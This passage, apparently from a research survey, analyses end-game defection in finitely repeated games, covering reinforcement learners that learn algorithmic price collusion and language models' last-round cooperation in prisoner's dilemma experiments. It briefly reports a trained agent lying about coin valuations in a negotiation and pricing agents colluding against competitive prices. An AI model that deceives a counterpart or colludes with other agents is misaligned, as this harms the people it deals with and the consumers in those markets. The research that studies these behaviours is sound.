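It is also useful to record how hard a deviation was to find. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one obscure weakness and a program that always resigns are equally exploitable, but the strong program's weakness is much harder to find. Whether cooperation survives further learning depends partly on whether a learner finds the last-round defection after a hundred games or a million.

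### Gains that the average hides

Even an exact average for the whole game leaves out what happens in particular rounds and after mistakes. The backward calculation also gives the gain at any later point. Here are some results for 10 rounds when both players use the strategy that defects only after being exploited:

| Situation | Player's remaining total without changing strategy | Best possible | Gain |
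|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the game | 30 | 32 | 2 |
| Round 10, after nine cooperative rounds | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Round 2, both defected by mistake in round 1 | 27 | 29 | 2 |
| Round 2, Ann alone defected by mistake: Bob's payoff | 25 | 29 | 4 |
| Round 2, Ann alone defected by mistake: Ann's payoff | 20 | 27 | 7 |

A mistake by both players does no lasting damage, but a mistake by Ann alone starts the same alternating retaliation as under tit-for-tat. The average of 0.2 a round covers only the first row.

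We can look for such problems in a neural policy by forcing a deviation. We let two trained agents play normally, override one agent's move in a chosen round, and then let both policies continue. We compare the payoffs with those from undisturbed play to see whether the deviating agent gained. The moves that follow show whether the other agent retaliates and whether cooperation returns. Without this test, grim trigger and unconditional cooperation look identical when each plays its own copy.

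Economists use forced deviations to study pricing algorithms, where undercutting a rival corresponds to defection. For example, Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, checks whether a one-period price change is profitable. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) also varies the length of the deviation and follows prices until cooperation resumes.

These pricing games have no known last period. When the end is known, we have to repeat the test in different rounds. In the 10-round example, forcing Ann to defect in round 1 lowers her total by 5 points, while forcing her to defect in round 10 raises it by 2. The test assumes that Ann returns to her usual strategy after the forced move, so it can miss a more profitable way to continue that a best-response learner could find.

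### Unfamiliar partners

Epsilon is a property of a pair of agents, and either may behave differently with a different partner. An agent trained only with a copy of itself may never have learned what to do when a partner defects.

Piche and colleagues tested their agents with partners that always cooperate, partners that always defect and language models prompted to play like tit-for-tat. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, their agents cooperated with copies of themselves and with partners that always cooperate. Against partners that always defect, they lost only the first round, then defected too.

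Piche and colleagues also trained best responses in a negotiation game where two players exchange messages and then divide coins. Against a frozen copy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the learner began to gain at the other's expense after about 50 training steps, sometimes by lying about which player valued the coins more. Against an agent trained with their own cooperative method, the learner ended up cooperating. They call this evidence of robustness but acknowledge that they have no worst-case guarantee. A better learner might still find a profitable deviation.

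A fixed set of partners can't replace best-response training either. Timbers and colleagues trained a poker agent that lost 0.72 points a game to a near-equilibrium opponent, but about 2.2 to opponents trained specifically to beat it.

### A prediction for the wrong game

All these measurements depend on knowing what game the agents were playing. In the first version of *Quantal Response Equilibrium as a Measure of Strategic Sophistication* (March 2026), Pechon-Elkins and Chun misidentified the game, an error they later corrected. Seven language models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and Pechon-Elkins and Chun wrote that the players knew it would last no more than 15 rounds. Standard theory predicts constant defection in such a game, so they presented the models' frequent cooperation as a departure from equilibrium.

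Pechon-Elkins and Chun checked the original records and found that every game had lasted exactly 15 rounds, but the prompts gave only the current round number. They withdrew the comparison because the models had no information about when the game would end.

A model that doesn't know the game's length can't plan to defect only in round 15. A best-response learner could, because it would learn the length by playing many 15-round games, even if no prompt stated it. Its measured gain would then apply to a game with a known end, so it would be weak evidence of the incentives the original models faced.

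The audit also found missing answers that had been recorded as defections. The models had a limit of 1,024 tokens, or word fragments, for each response, and some used them all on hidden reasoning and returned no answer, which the software counted as defection. This accounted for 1,498 of the 1,920 moves by one model, Kimi K2. Pechon-Elkins and Chun had praised Kimi K2's apparent skill at timing its defections in the first version.

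These errors produced what looked like an end-game effect. In the original records, cooperation fell to 76 percent as the games went on, but among valid answers the rate was about 94 percent in the first two rounds and about 90 percent in rounds 11 to 15.

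## Do reinforcement learners cooperate until near the end?

Reinforcement learners repeat moves that earned more than expected and drop moves that earned less. They don't reason backward from the end of a game, so they learn to defect in the last round only if defecting there earned more during training. Very few experiments have let both learners see which round is the last. In *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets*, Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi (2024) ran an early test, using pricing agents in a market with a fixed end date. Two types of agent learned to keep prices above the competitive level, but only one cut its prices near the end.

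### What the learning update measures

Policy-gradient methods adjust the probability of each move after the agent has played one or more games. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, give a standard version of the formula. If γ is the discount factor, the adjustment for the move in round t is proportional to

γᵗ⁻¹ × (payoffs from round t to the end − the payoff the agent expected).

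Payoffs from earlier rounds drop out, because the move in round t can't have affected them. In round 100 only one payoff remains. Against a cooperator, it is 5 if the agent defects and 3 if it cooperates. The gain from defecting, T − R, is therefore not divided by N.

The factor γᵗ⁻¹ shrinks the weight of a gain in round t, as the ex ante measure of epsilon does. With the discount factor of 0.96 that Foerster and colleagues use, the factor is about 0.018 in round 100, so a gain of 2 points in that round counts as much as 0.035 points in round 1. Many implementations leave this factor out.

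Q-learning, the other common method, keeps an estimate of the total future payoff for each move in each situation. After a move, the learner shifts its estimate part of the way towards

payoff now + γ × the highest estimate in the next situation.

Nothing follows the last round, so the learner compares the payoff of 5 for defecting against a cooperator with the 3 for cooperating. This is the contemporaneous measure, under which grim trigger is an epsilon-equilibrium only if epsilon is at least 2, however long the game is.

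The learner still has to discover the gain. Suppose a Q-learner's estimate for defecting in round 100 starts at 1 point, and each update moves it a tenth of the way to the latest payoff. The estimate rises above 3 only after seven last-round defections against a cooperator. Against grim trigger, a learner that defects at random in 1 percent of rounds makes such a defection in only 37 of every 10,000 games, so seven of them take about 1,900 games.

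Noise is a smaller problem for a Q-learner that stores a separate estimate for each round, because the partner's move in the last round is the only source of noise in the payoff it learns from there. A neural network uses the same weights in every round, so updates from the other 99 rounds also change what it does in round 100. If the partner retaliates, nearly all of those updates favour cooperation.

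### Seeing the round number

An agent that can't tell the rounds apart must defect with the same probability in every round. Suppose it almost always cooperates with a tit-for-tat player, and training slightly raises its probability of defecting. A single defection loses 1 point overall if it happens in any of the first 99 rounds and gains 2 points if it happens in the last. Added up over all 100 rounds, these effects come to −97, so training lowers the probability again. If the agent sees the round number, it can learn a separate probability for round 100, which training raises.

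*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) argues that, because of the folk theorem, saying that an algorithm "converged to an equilibrium" of a repeated game gives almost no information. If the last round is visible, however, it means that the algorithm always defects.

Training software usually stops a game after a fixed number of rounds, even when researchers want to study an endless one. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) recommends letting the agent observe how much time remains if the limit is part of the task. If the limit is only a convenience, the paper recommends adding to the update an estimate of what the agent would have earned had the game continued, a method called partial-episode bootstrapping.

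This choice can reverse the incentive in the last round. Take an agent that cooperates with a tit-for-tat player and has a discount factor of 0.96. It values continued cooperation at 3/(1 − 0.96) = 75 points. If it defects, its best plan is to accept one round of exploitation and then resume cooperation, which is worth 0.96 × 75 = 72 points. With bootstrapping, the update in round 100 compares

- cooperating: 3 + 0.96 × 75 = 75 points
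- defecting: 5 + 0.96 × 72 = 74.1 points

With bootstrapping in the last round, the estimated value of cooperating is 0.9 points higher than that of defecting, although the agent will never collect the future payoffs included in the estimate. Without bootstrapping, defecting is worth 2 points more. Reports of a 100-round game therefore also have to state how the update treats round 100.

Researchers who want cooperation can avoid a fixed end. *AI4GCC -- Track 3* (2023) suggests drawing the length of each training game at random.

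### Selling tickets until departure

Friedrich and colleagues modelled two airlines that sell seats on the same route until the day of departure. The game has 20 periods. In each period, both airlines choose one of 15 prices at the same time, knowing the previous prices, how many seats each has left and the current period.

The sellers can choose among many prices, but their incentives resemble those of a prisoner's dilemma. Each has a unit cost of 1 and a total stock of 8,800 units. Each sells about 440 units a period and earns about 305 at the competitive price of 1.693, compared with about 365 units and 338 in earnings at 1.925, the price that maximises their joint profit. Friedrich and colleagues argue by backward induction that the only equilibrium is competitive pricing in every period.

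We can also use their demand formula to calculate how much a seller gains by undercutting the other in the last period. If one seller charges 1.925 in period 20, the other can earn about 412 instead of 338 by charging about 1.67. That raises its profit for the period by 22 percent, but its profit for the whole game by only 1.1 percent.

Friedrich and colleagues trained 100 pairs of agents with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and 100 pairs with Deep Q-Networks (DQN). PPO is a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. DQN is a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network for its estimates and learns repeatedly from stored experience. The PPO pairs played 1,000 training games and the DQN pairs played 50,000.

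PPO and DQN agents both learned to price competitively at first, because each agent's random exploration made it too unpredictable for its rival to cooperate with. As exploration declined, their prices rose together. Friedrich and colleagues measured collusion with an index that is 0 at competitive profits and 1 at the highest joint profit. The index averaged 0.43 for PPO and 0.23 for DQN over the last tenth of training. Earlier studies had found higher values in simpler pricing games with no end.

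The two algorithms differed near the end:

- **DQN** agents raised their prices gradually during the game, and then both cut them shortly before it ended. When Friedrich and colleagues removed the stock limits, the agents charged high prices from the start but still cut them near the end.
- **PPO** agents started with high prices and slowly undercut each other, but they finished the game at a collusive price.

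The difference between PPO and DQN may be due more to the amount of training than to the algorithms. A PPO agent played the last period only 1,000 times, compared with 50,000 times for a DQN agent. Training PPO for longer and recording its price in period 20 would show whether it finds the same gain, only more slowly.

### How the agents responded to price cuts

Friedrich and colleagues also forced one trained agent to cut its price in period 1 or period 9. The DQN rival also cut its price slightly, and both soon returned to their earlier prices. Over the whole game, the deviating agent neither gained nor lost from the cut, while its rival lost about 0.2 percent of its profit. PPO agents didn't punish strongly either.

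So a single early price cut brought no benefit, even though the retaliation was mild. But these tests don't measure epsilon, and neither forced a price cut in the final periods, when the rival has little or no time to respond.

The DQN agents' learned responses changed with the period. In the middle of the game, an agent that had just cut its price tended to raise it back to the earlier level or higher. At the beginning and near the end, it tended to cut further, as a seller expecting a price war might.

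### When competition returned

Collusion survived moderate changes to most settings, but some changes weakened it:

- Agents priced more competitively when they had lower learning rates or smaller stocks.
- Shorter games produced less collusion. This fits the formula (T − R)/N, but Friedrich and colleagues point to a different cause, which is that a longer game leaves more time to punish deviations.
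- PPO became competitive when each update used data from a very large number of parallel games. Its prices quickly fell to the competitive level and stayed there.

Friedrich and colleagues attribute the last result to noise, suggesting that the variety of games in each batch prevented the agents from making out their rival's underlying strategy. Alternatively, averaging over more games may have reduced the noise, making the gain from undercutting easier to detect. Either way, these agents never began to collude, so the result is about how collusion starts rather than how it unravels.

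Hiding the current period had little effect. The collusion index fell from 0.43 to 0.36 for PPO and from 0.23 to 0.19 for DQN. If a visible end were the main obstacle to collusion, hiding it should have raised the index. However, an agent could still estimate the period from its own stock, which shrinks by roughly 365 to 440 units a period. Only a game without such a clue would properly test what happens when agents can't tell how close the end is.

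### Does random exploration explain it?

Friedrich and colleagues suggest that learners are unlikely to discover the whole backward-induction argument because their exploration is often random. This is plausible for the first step, that defecting in the last round gives a higher payoff, but less convincing for the later steps, since a learner can discover them one at a time.

Suppose two Q-learners, Ann and Bob, play the 100-round prisoner's dilemma, keeping separate estimates for each round and not discounting future rewards. Ann has learned to defect in round 100, while Bob still cooperates in that round unless Ann defected in round 99. Over the last two rounds, Ann gets 3 + 5 = 8 points if she cooperates in round 99 and 5 + 1 = 6 if she defects.

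Bob then learns to defect in round 100 as well, so cooperating in round 99 is now worth only 3 + 1 = 4 points to Ann. As she keeps cooperating, her estimate of that value falls from 8 towards 4. When it drops below 6, she starts to defect in round 99 without having explored. The same thing can then happen in round 98, so it is harder for learners of this type to start defecting than to extend defection to earlier rounds.

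The DQN agents did take the first step, so something else must have kept the price cuts from spreading back through the game. Three features of their training could have contributed:

- One network produced the estimates for all 20 periods, so what an agent learned about period 20 could not easily be kept apart from what it knew about period 15.
- Each agent learned from a store of 200,000 past experiences, or about 10,000 games. Much of that data showed how its rival used to behave. Friedrich and colleagues found more collusion when this store was larger, which supports this explanation.
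- By the end of training, agents explored in only 1.5 percent of periods. If they chose among the 15 prices at random, they tried any particular price in the last period about once in 1,000 games.

Cooperation might also have still been unravelling when training stopped. But with limited stocks, collusion levelled off and stayed level when Friedrich and colleagues extended the training, which counts against this possibility.

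### Proofs for games that never end

Theorists have proved that some learners reach cooperation, but in games without a last round. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2025) studies a Q-learner that plays against a copy of itself. Both copies use the same table of estimates and remember only the previous round. The game never ends, future rewards are discounted, and the learners have no round number to observe.

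Under certain conditions on the starting estimates, the learner moves from constant defection to a strategy called Pavlov, or win-stay, lose-shift. A Pavlov player cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round, and defects otherwise. The simplest version of the proof has no exploration:

1. Both copies defect, and their estimate for defecting after mutual defection falls. The starting estimate for cooperating is optimistic, so at some point it becomes the higher of the two and both copies cooperate.
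2. They still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between cooperating together and defecting together. This lowers their estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation.
3. Once that estimate falls below the one for cooperating, they cooperate in every round.

The copies always make the same move, so they learn only from mutual cooperation, worth 3 points each, and mutual defection, worth 1, and never receive the temptation payoff of 5. This could also preserve cooperation in the last round of a finite game, because identical copies that defect together in round 100 get 1 point each instead of 3. Bertrand and colleagues extended the proof to learners that explore a little and observed the same shift to cooperation in experiments with deep Q-learning.

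The result doesn't cover the running example. A player who defects against Pavlov gains T − R and then loses R − P in one round of mutual defection, so deterring defection requires a discount factor above (T − R)/(R − P). With the example's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this ratio is 1, so no discount factor is high enough. If the temptation payoff were 4, any discount factor above one half would be high enough.

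Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, study which of the many equilibria of an endless game learners will reach. Their players form beliefs about each other's strategies, choose nearly the best response and test those beliefs against what they observe. Players replace beliefs that fail the test and, occasionally, ones that pass. A player with a low payoff replaces passing beliefs more often, so the worst-off player is the most likely to disrupt an outcome. If everyone follows the same rule, play settles in the long run on approximate equilibria that make the lowest payoff as high as possible.

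Wang and Wu apply this to firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce. If the firms are patient enough, remember enough and observe each other accurately enough, each firm earns more than the competitive profit in every long-run outcome.

This result would change if the agents could see when the game ends. Wang and Wu count strategies as an approximate equilibrium only if no player can gain more than epsilon by changing strategy, whatever the starting situation. If the situation included the round number, their condition would be the contemporaneous test, which grim trigger passes only if epsilon is at least T − R.

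Retaliation seems to matter a great deal for collusion in endless pricing games. In *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) added a penalty to the payoffs of Q-learners that grows with the difference between how an agent acts after its rival cooperates and how it acts after its rival defects. This penalty and a second measure, which steers agents' expectations towards competition, together greatly reduced collusion. Agents can't retaliate after a last round, so collusion that depends on retaliation should be weakest in that round. Sivachandran and Paleja did not test this, because their agents played an endless game and saw only recent moves.

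### Partners from separate training runs

In all the experiments so far, agents learned alongside the partners they were later tested with. Companies are more likely to train pricing agents separately and then let them compete. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang study this situation in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026). Their games are finite, but the players don't know when a game will end.

Luo and colleagues studied a game in which each seller chooses an already trained agent and a rule for how quickly it keeps adapting. They simulated many pairings of these choices and looked for equilibria among them. They tested Q-learning, language models and a method called UCB, which favours options that might turn out to pay well. When the sellers had equal costs, each of the three had at least one equilibrium that led to collusion.

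Collusion among the Q-learners declined when the interaction was shorter or when agents started with pessimistic expectations. Unequal costs reduced it substantially. Two Q-learners from separate training runs could, without any adaptation, earn less than they would have under competitive pricing.

Luo and colleagues also found no evidence that the trained pairs used credible threats of retaliation, so the pairs' collusion is harder to explain as an equilibrium in the style of grim trigger. The agents may have learned to charge high prices together without learning what to do when a partner cuts its price.

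### Agents that anticipate their partner's learning

An ordinary learner treats its partner as fixed during each update. Foerster and colleagues designed a method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), that takes the partner's next update into account. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the two agents' strategies and V₁ for the first agent's expected payoff. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent changes θ₁ to raise

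V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the step that the partner would take to improve its own payoff. This step depends on θ₁. If the first agent rewards cooperation and punishes defection, its partner's next step will be towards cooperation, which benefits the first agent.

Foerster and colleagues compared LOLA agents with ordinary learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation pays −1 and mutual defection pays −2. Over 50 training runs, ordinary learners averaged −1.98 a round, which is almost constant defection. LOLA agents averaged −1.06, and their play matched tit-for-tat 81 percent of the time. When LOLA agents had to estimate their learning updates from sampled games instead of calculating them exactly, their average fell to −1.17 and their match with tit-for-tat fell to 66 percent.

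The game had no last round. Even if it had, the agents could not have learned to defect only then, because they used memory-one strategies, which depend only on the previous round's moves.

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) explains why learning-aware agents cooperate. A learning-aware agent first learns to extort ordinary learners by pushing them to cooperate on unfair terms. When two extorting agents meet, each pushes the other towards cooperation. Training therefore needs both ordinary and learning-aware partners. In groups of only learning-aware agents, all of them ended up defecting.

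Meulemans and colleagues also found something like an end-game effect. They had a learning-aware agent play a series of games against an ordinary learner that updated its strategy after each batch. The learning-aware agent encouraged its partner to cooperate early in the series, then exploited that cooperation towards the end, when the partner had few updates left in which to respond. A player in round 100 is in a similar position, because the other player has no later round in which to retaliate.

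The agents received no round number, but they had recurrent networks and saw the whole history, so they may have learned to tell how far the series had gone. They may also have been reacting to how cooperative their partner had become. Running the agents on series of different lengths would help separate these explanations.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents to cooperate using standard methods, without building in any model of the partner's learning. The agents played half of their games against other learners and half against memory-one players with randomly chosen strategies, and had to work out from the moves which type of partner they faced. When the researchers removed the memory-one players, or told the agents who their partner was, the agents ended up defecting.

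Weis and colleagues used games of exactly 100 rounds in place of endless ones, judging this long enough for their small networks to behave as if the game had no end. The agents saw the full history but no round number, and the experiment wasn't designed to test whether their recurrent networks learned to count rounds.

Advantage Alignment, another recent method, might encourage cooperation even in a visible last round. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives its formula, which adds the partner's benefit from a move to the agent's own. The weight on the partner's benefit depends on how much better than expected the agent has done in earlier rounds. With the running payoffs, cooperating with a cooperative partner in the last round lowers the agent's payoff by 2 points and raises the partner's by 3, so the update favours cooperation if the weight exceeds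 two thirds. But an agent whose partner always cooperates soon comes to expect it, so its results are no longer better than expected and the weight falls to zero.

### Few tests with a visible last round

Only Friedrich and colleagues gave their agents both a fixed end and a direct view of the time remaining:

| Study | Length of the game | What the agents could see |
|---|---|---|
| Friedrich and colleagues | 20 periods | The current period, previous prices and remaining stocks |
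| Bertrand and colleagues | Endless | The previous round |
| Wang and Wu | Endless | The current situation, which can include recent signals of others' moves |
| Sivachandran and Paleja | Endless | Recent moves |
| Luo and colleagues | Finite, with an end unknown to the players | Previous prices |
| Foerster and colleagues | Endless | The previous round |
| Meulemans and colleagues | Endless in the analysis, finite in the experiments with neural networks | The previous round in the analysis, the full history in the experiments |
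| Weis and colleagues | 100 rounds | The full history, but no round number |

None of these learning-aware agents could see the round number. Friedrich and colleagues suggest testing such agents in markets like theirs, and expect that the agents might collude more strongly or exploit other sellers.

LOLA would be easy to test in a short prisoner's dilemma. In a 10-round game, a strategy that depends only on the round number and the previous outcome has 37 probabilities, few enough to calculate every update exactly.

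Theory doesn't determine what LOLA agents would do in round 10. The ordinary part of the update favours defection, because defecting gains 2 points, but the part that anticipates the partner's learning may favour cooperation. If Ann cooperates in round 10 only when Bob cooperated in round 9, she gives him a reason to learn to cooperate in round 9, and his cooperation is worth up to 3 points to her. The outcome would depend on how fast she expects him to learn.

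## What do language-model agents do in the last round?

Researchers can tell a language model exactly how long a game will last with one sentence in the prompt. Most experiments with reinforcement learners lack such a known end. Some language models cooperate even in the last round, though defecting would earn them more, while others defect only in that round.

### Exactly ten rounds

Pal and colleagues ran 10-round games, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, between five models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each model played one game against every other model and one against itself, making 15 games in total. The prompt called the two moves L and R, gave the current round number and listed all earlier moves and points. In one treatment, the prompt said the interaction would last 10 rounds. In the other, it said at least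 10.

When the prompt gave the game's length as "at least 10" rounds, every model cooperated in every round. When the length was exactly 10, GPT-5 cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth in all five of its games. The other four models still cooperated in every round.

A model that cooperates with a cooperator in round 10 finishes with 30 points when it could have had 32. It gives up 2 points, or about 6 percent of its best possible score. We can also work out epsilon for each pairing, using the models' answers in a separate test to predict how they would react to an earlier defection:

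| Pairing | Scores | Largest deviation gain | Smallest epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models that cooperate throughout | 30 and 30 | 2 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5 and a model that cooperates throughout | 32 and 27 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 28 and 28 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Two models that always defect | 10 and 10 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, GPT-5 is already playing its best response, but the cooperative model could raise its score from 27 to 30 by defecting from round 9 on. Two copies of GPT-5 are no closer to equilibrium than two models that cooperate to the end, because either copy could gain 2 points by defecting one round earlier.

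Pal and colleagues conclude that none of the models used backward induction. This is hard to establish for GPT-5, which had a good reason to wait until round 10 to defect. If it defects in round 9, it gets 5 + 1 = 6 points over the last two rounds. If it waits, it gets 3 + 5 = 8 points if its partner cooperates in round 10 and 3 + 1 = 4 if not. Waiting is therefore better when the partner is more than 50% likely to cooperate in round 10, and four of the five models GPT-5 played did.

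For the other models, defecting in round 10 required only recognizing that it was the last round and comparing 5 points with 3, without any backward induction. Most of them could make that comparison in a simpler setting. When Pal and colleagues described a single game with no further interaction, Claude and GPT-4o defected in all 50 trials and Gemini in 42, while Llama cooperated in all 50. Yet Claude and GPT-4o cooperated when the game was the tenth of ten, where the incentives were the same.

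These results come from very few games, since each pairing played only once in each treatment. Pal and colleagues also chose settings that make a model's answers nearly deterministic, so 50 identical answers are weaker evidence than 50 independent ones would be.

### The strategies behind the cooperation

In the separate test, Pal and colleagues asked each model what it would do in the first round and after each possible outcome of the previous round. The prompt said only that there would be "several rounds". The table shows how often each model cooperated in 50 trials:

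| Model | First round | After mutual cooperation | After being exploited | After exploiting the other | After mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 |

GPT-4o gives the same answers as grim trigger. All five strategies are exact equilibria of the endless game when each model plays a copy of itself. If each round has a 1 percent chance of being the last, only GPT-4o's and Llama's strategies are still exact equilibria.

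None of these strategies is an equilibrium when players know that the tenth round is the last. Against each of the four that always open with cooperation, the best possible total over ten rounds is 32 points, 2 more than from cooperating throughout. The possible gain is therefore the same against GPT-4o, which punishes permanently, and Llama, which often forgives.

Pal and colleagues also raised the gain from defecting, x, from 0 to 10. Each player got 10 for mutual cooperation and x for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector got 10 + x and the cooperator got 0. When x is 10, the two players' combined payoff is 20 whatever they do, so cooperation has no purpose, even for a player who cares equally about both scores. Claude, GPT-4o and Llama still opened with cooperation in all 50 trials, while GPT-5 did so in 8 and Gemini in 14.

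So at least three of the models seem to have cooperated without working out its payoff. They may have been following a familiar pattern of play, or they may tend to choose whichever move looks cooperative.

### Twenty-five models against mixed opponents

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers. The prompts stated the total number of rounds as well as the current round, and the models could write out their reasoning before choosing. The analysis of the last round covers 7,668 ten-round games. The table gives the percentage of cooperative moves for eight of the models:

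| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 | All rounds after the opponent cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 | 92.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 64.8 | 56.3 | 90.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 58.9 | 58.9 | 91.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 | 88.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0 | 77.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5 | 30.4 | 0 | 62.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 | 72.2 |
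| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 2.1 |

These averages combine different kinds of games and very different opponents. Four of the games are prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs, and the others include public goods games, in which players decide how much to contribute to a shared fund. Nine of the larger models, including all the Claude and Gemini models in the table, played only against fixed strategies, once for each combination of game and strategy. The prisoner's dilemma had 13 such strategies, among them tit-for-tat, constant defection and random play. GPT-5 Nano was in a group of 16 mostly smaller models that also played each other and themselves.

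The 57 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 is an average over opponents that had just cooperated and opponents that had just defected. Over the whole game, it cooperated 92.8 percent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5 percent of the time after its opponent had defected. If the same rates applied in round 10, an average of 57 percent would mean that about 59 percent of its opponents had cooperated in round 9. Retaliation against hostile opponents could then explain the whole decline from round 1, without any end-game effect. To calculate how many points the models gave up, we would need to know how they responded to cooperative opponents in round 10 alone, which Affonso does not report.

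The mixture of opponents matters less for Gemini 3 Pro, which defected in round 10 in all 61 of its games. Affonso compares this pattern to the model of Kreps and colleagues, in which selfish players build a reputation for cooperating. A simpler possible explanation is that Gemini 3 Pro's opponents included tit-for-tat and grim trigger, and defecting in the last round is the best response to both.

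GPT-5 Nano comes closest to the equilibrium prediction, but it does badly against many opponents. A player that always defects against tit-for-tat for ten rounds gets 14 points out of a possible 32. It gives up 18 points, nine times as many as a player that cooperates to the end.

GPT-4.1's result suggests that last-round play may depend on whether a model can reason before it answers. GPT-4.1 almost always defected in round 10, whereas the older GPT-4o cooperated in the last round of Pal and colleagues' games. Pal and colleagues asked for a single letter and no explanation, so a model without a separate reasoning stage had to choose immediately. GPT-5, the only model to defect in the last round of those games, ran with high reasoning effort. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also reasons before it answers, cooperated to the end. Testing one model with and without room to reason would show how much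 reasoning affects the choice.

Results for one model may not apply to its successors. In Affonso's cooperation games, the average for OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano, while the average for Google's Flash models rose from 8.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8 percent for Gemini 3.

### Known ends and random ends

A model could react to the words "ten rounds" without tracking which round it is in. Teo (2026) tested this in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, using Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters.

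Groups of four played a public goods game for ten rounds. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a shared fund, which paid each player 0.4 tokens for every token in it. A contributed token therefore costs its owner 0.6 tokens and earns the group 1.6. If everyone contributes all 20, each player gets 32 tokens a round. A player who keeps all 20 in the last round while the others contribute theirs gets 44, a gain of 12.

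The largest instruction-tuned model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the prompt described a random end than when it described a fixed one. The smaller models didn't react to the difference. But even when Teo pointed out the final round, the largest model contributed its usual amount at all but one randomness setting. In comparable human groups, contributions fell by about 0.9 tokens a round, while the models' contributions stayed level or rose slightly.

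Teo concludes that the models retrieve a response suited to the general type of game rather than working out what to do in each round. The results fit this account but don't show how the models reached their answers. A preference for contributing that depends on how the prompt describes the game would produce the same results. Teo's models were also much smaller than those that defected in the last round in Affonso's study.

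In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) gave six language models the instructions from an earlier human experiment. Like the human players, the models cooperated more when the game might continue, but they responded less than humans to changes in the situation. The humans cooperated in 21 percent of rounds when they knew the game would last four rounds, and in 38 percent when it could end after any round but lasted four on average. They cooperated less in shorter games, in 10 percent of rounds when they knew the game would last two rounds and 27 percent when it lasted two on average.

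A model can also mention the end of the game without acting on it. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, asked models to explain their moves in games that ended at random. In one version, each round had a 75 percent chance of being the last, which left a 25 percent chance of another round, half of what grim trigger needs to deter defection. An OpenAI model cited the 75 percent figure but still cooperated, reasoning that this might build trust if the game went on. Only 3 of its 10 explanations in this version mentioned the horizon, compared with 146 of 148 for a Gemini model.

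The strongest sign that a known end can stop cooperation from the beginning comes from a different game. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied a donation game, in which one player can accept a loss to give another a larger benefit. Players never met the same partner twice, so a donor could benefit only through reputation. In some versions, the recipient could send everyone a message about how the donor had behaved. Each model had instructions to pursue its own long-term interest.

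DeepSeek-V3.1 in reasoning mode always cooperated, and OpenAI's o4-mini did so 98 percent of the time, when the game had no end and players could share messages. The reasoning models mostly defected when the game had a fixed length, even with messages, but some models without a reasoning stage still cooperated often.

The reasoning models may have worked backward from the end, or they may have recognised a textbook case in which cooperation fails. They defected long before the last round, unlike GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. This difference may be due to whether players met the same partner again. A player who does can expect that partner to return its cooperation directly, so it has a stronger reason to wait until the last round to defect.

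### What the prompt asks for

Even when a prompt gives the points for each outcome, the model may have to guess how much its user wants it to care about the other player. Giving the model an explicit goal can completely change its behaviour.

In the test with "several rounds", Pal and colleagues added one sentence telling the models to maximise their own points. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o had usually or always opened with cooperation, but with the added sentence they opened with defection in all 50 trials. GPT-5 and Llama still cooperated in the first round and after mutual cooperation. A prompt to "think about winning" had a similar effect.

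Against a partner who reciprocates, constant defection earns about 1 point a round, while mutual cooperation earns 3, so the models that switched were not calculating better. The original prompt had already said that the final reward was the total number of points. The extra sentence seems to have made these models play more competitively in general, even though doing so worked against the goal stated in that sentence.

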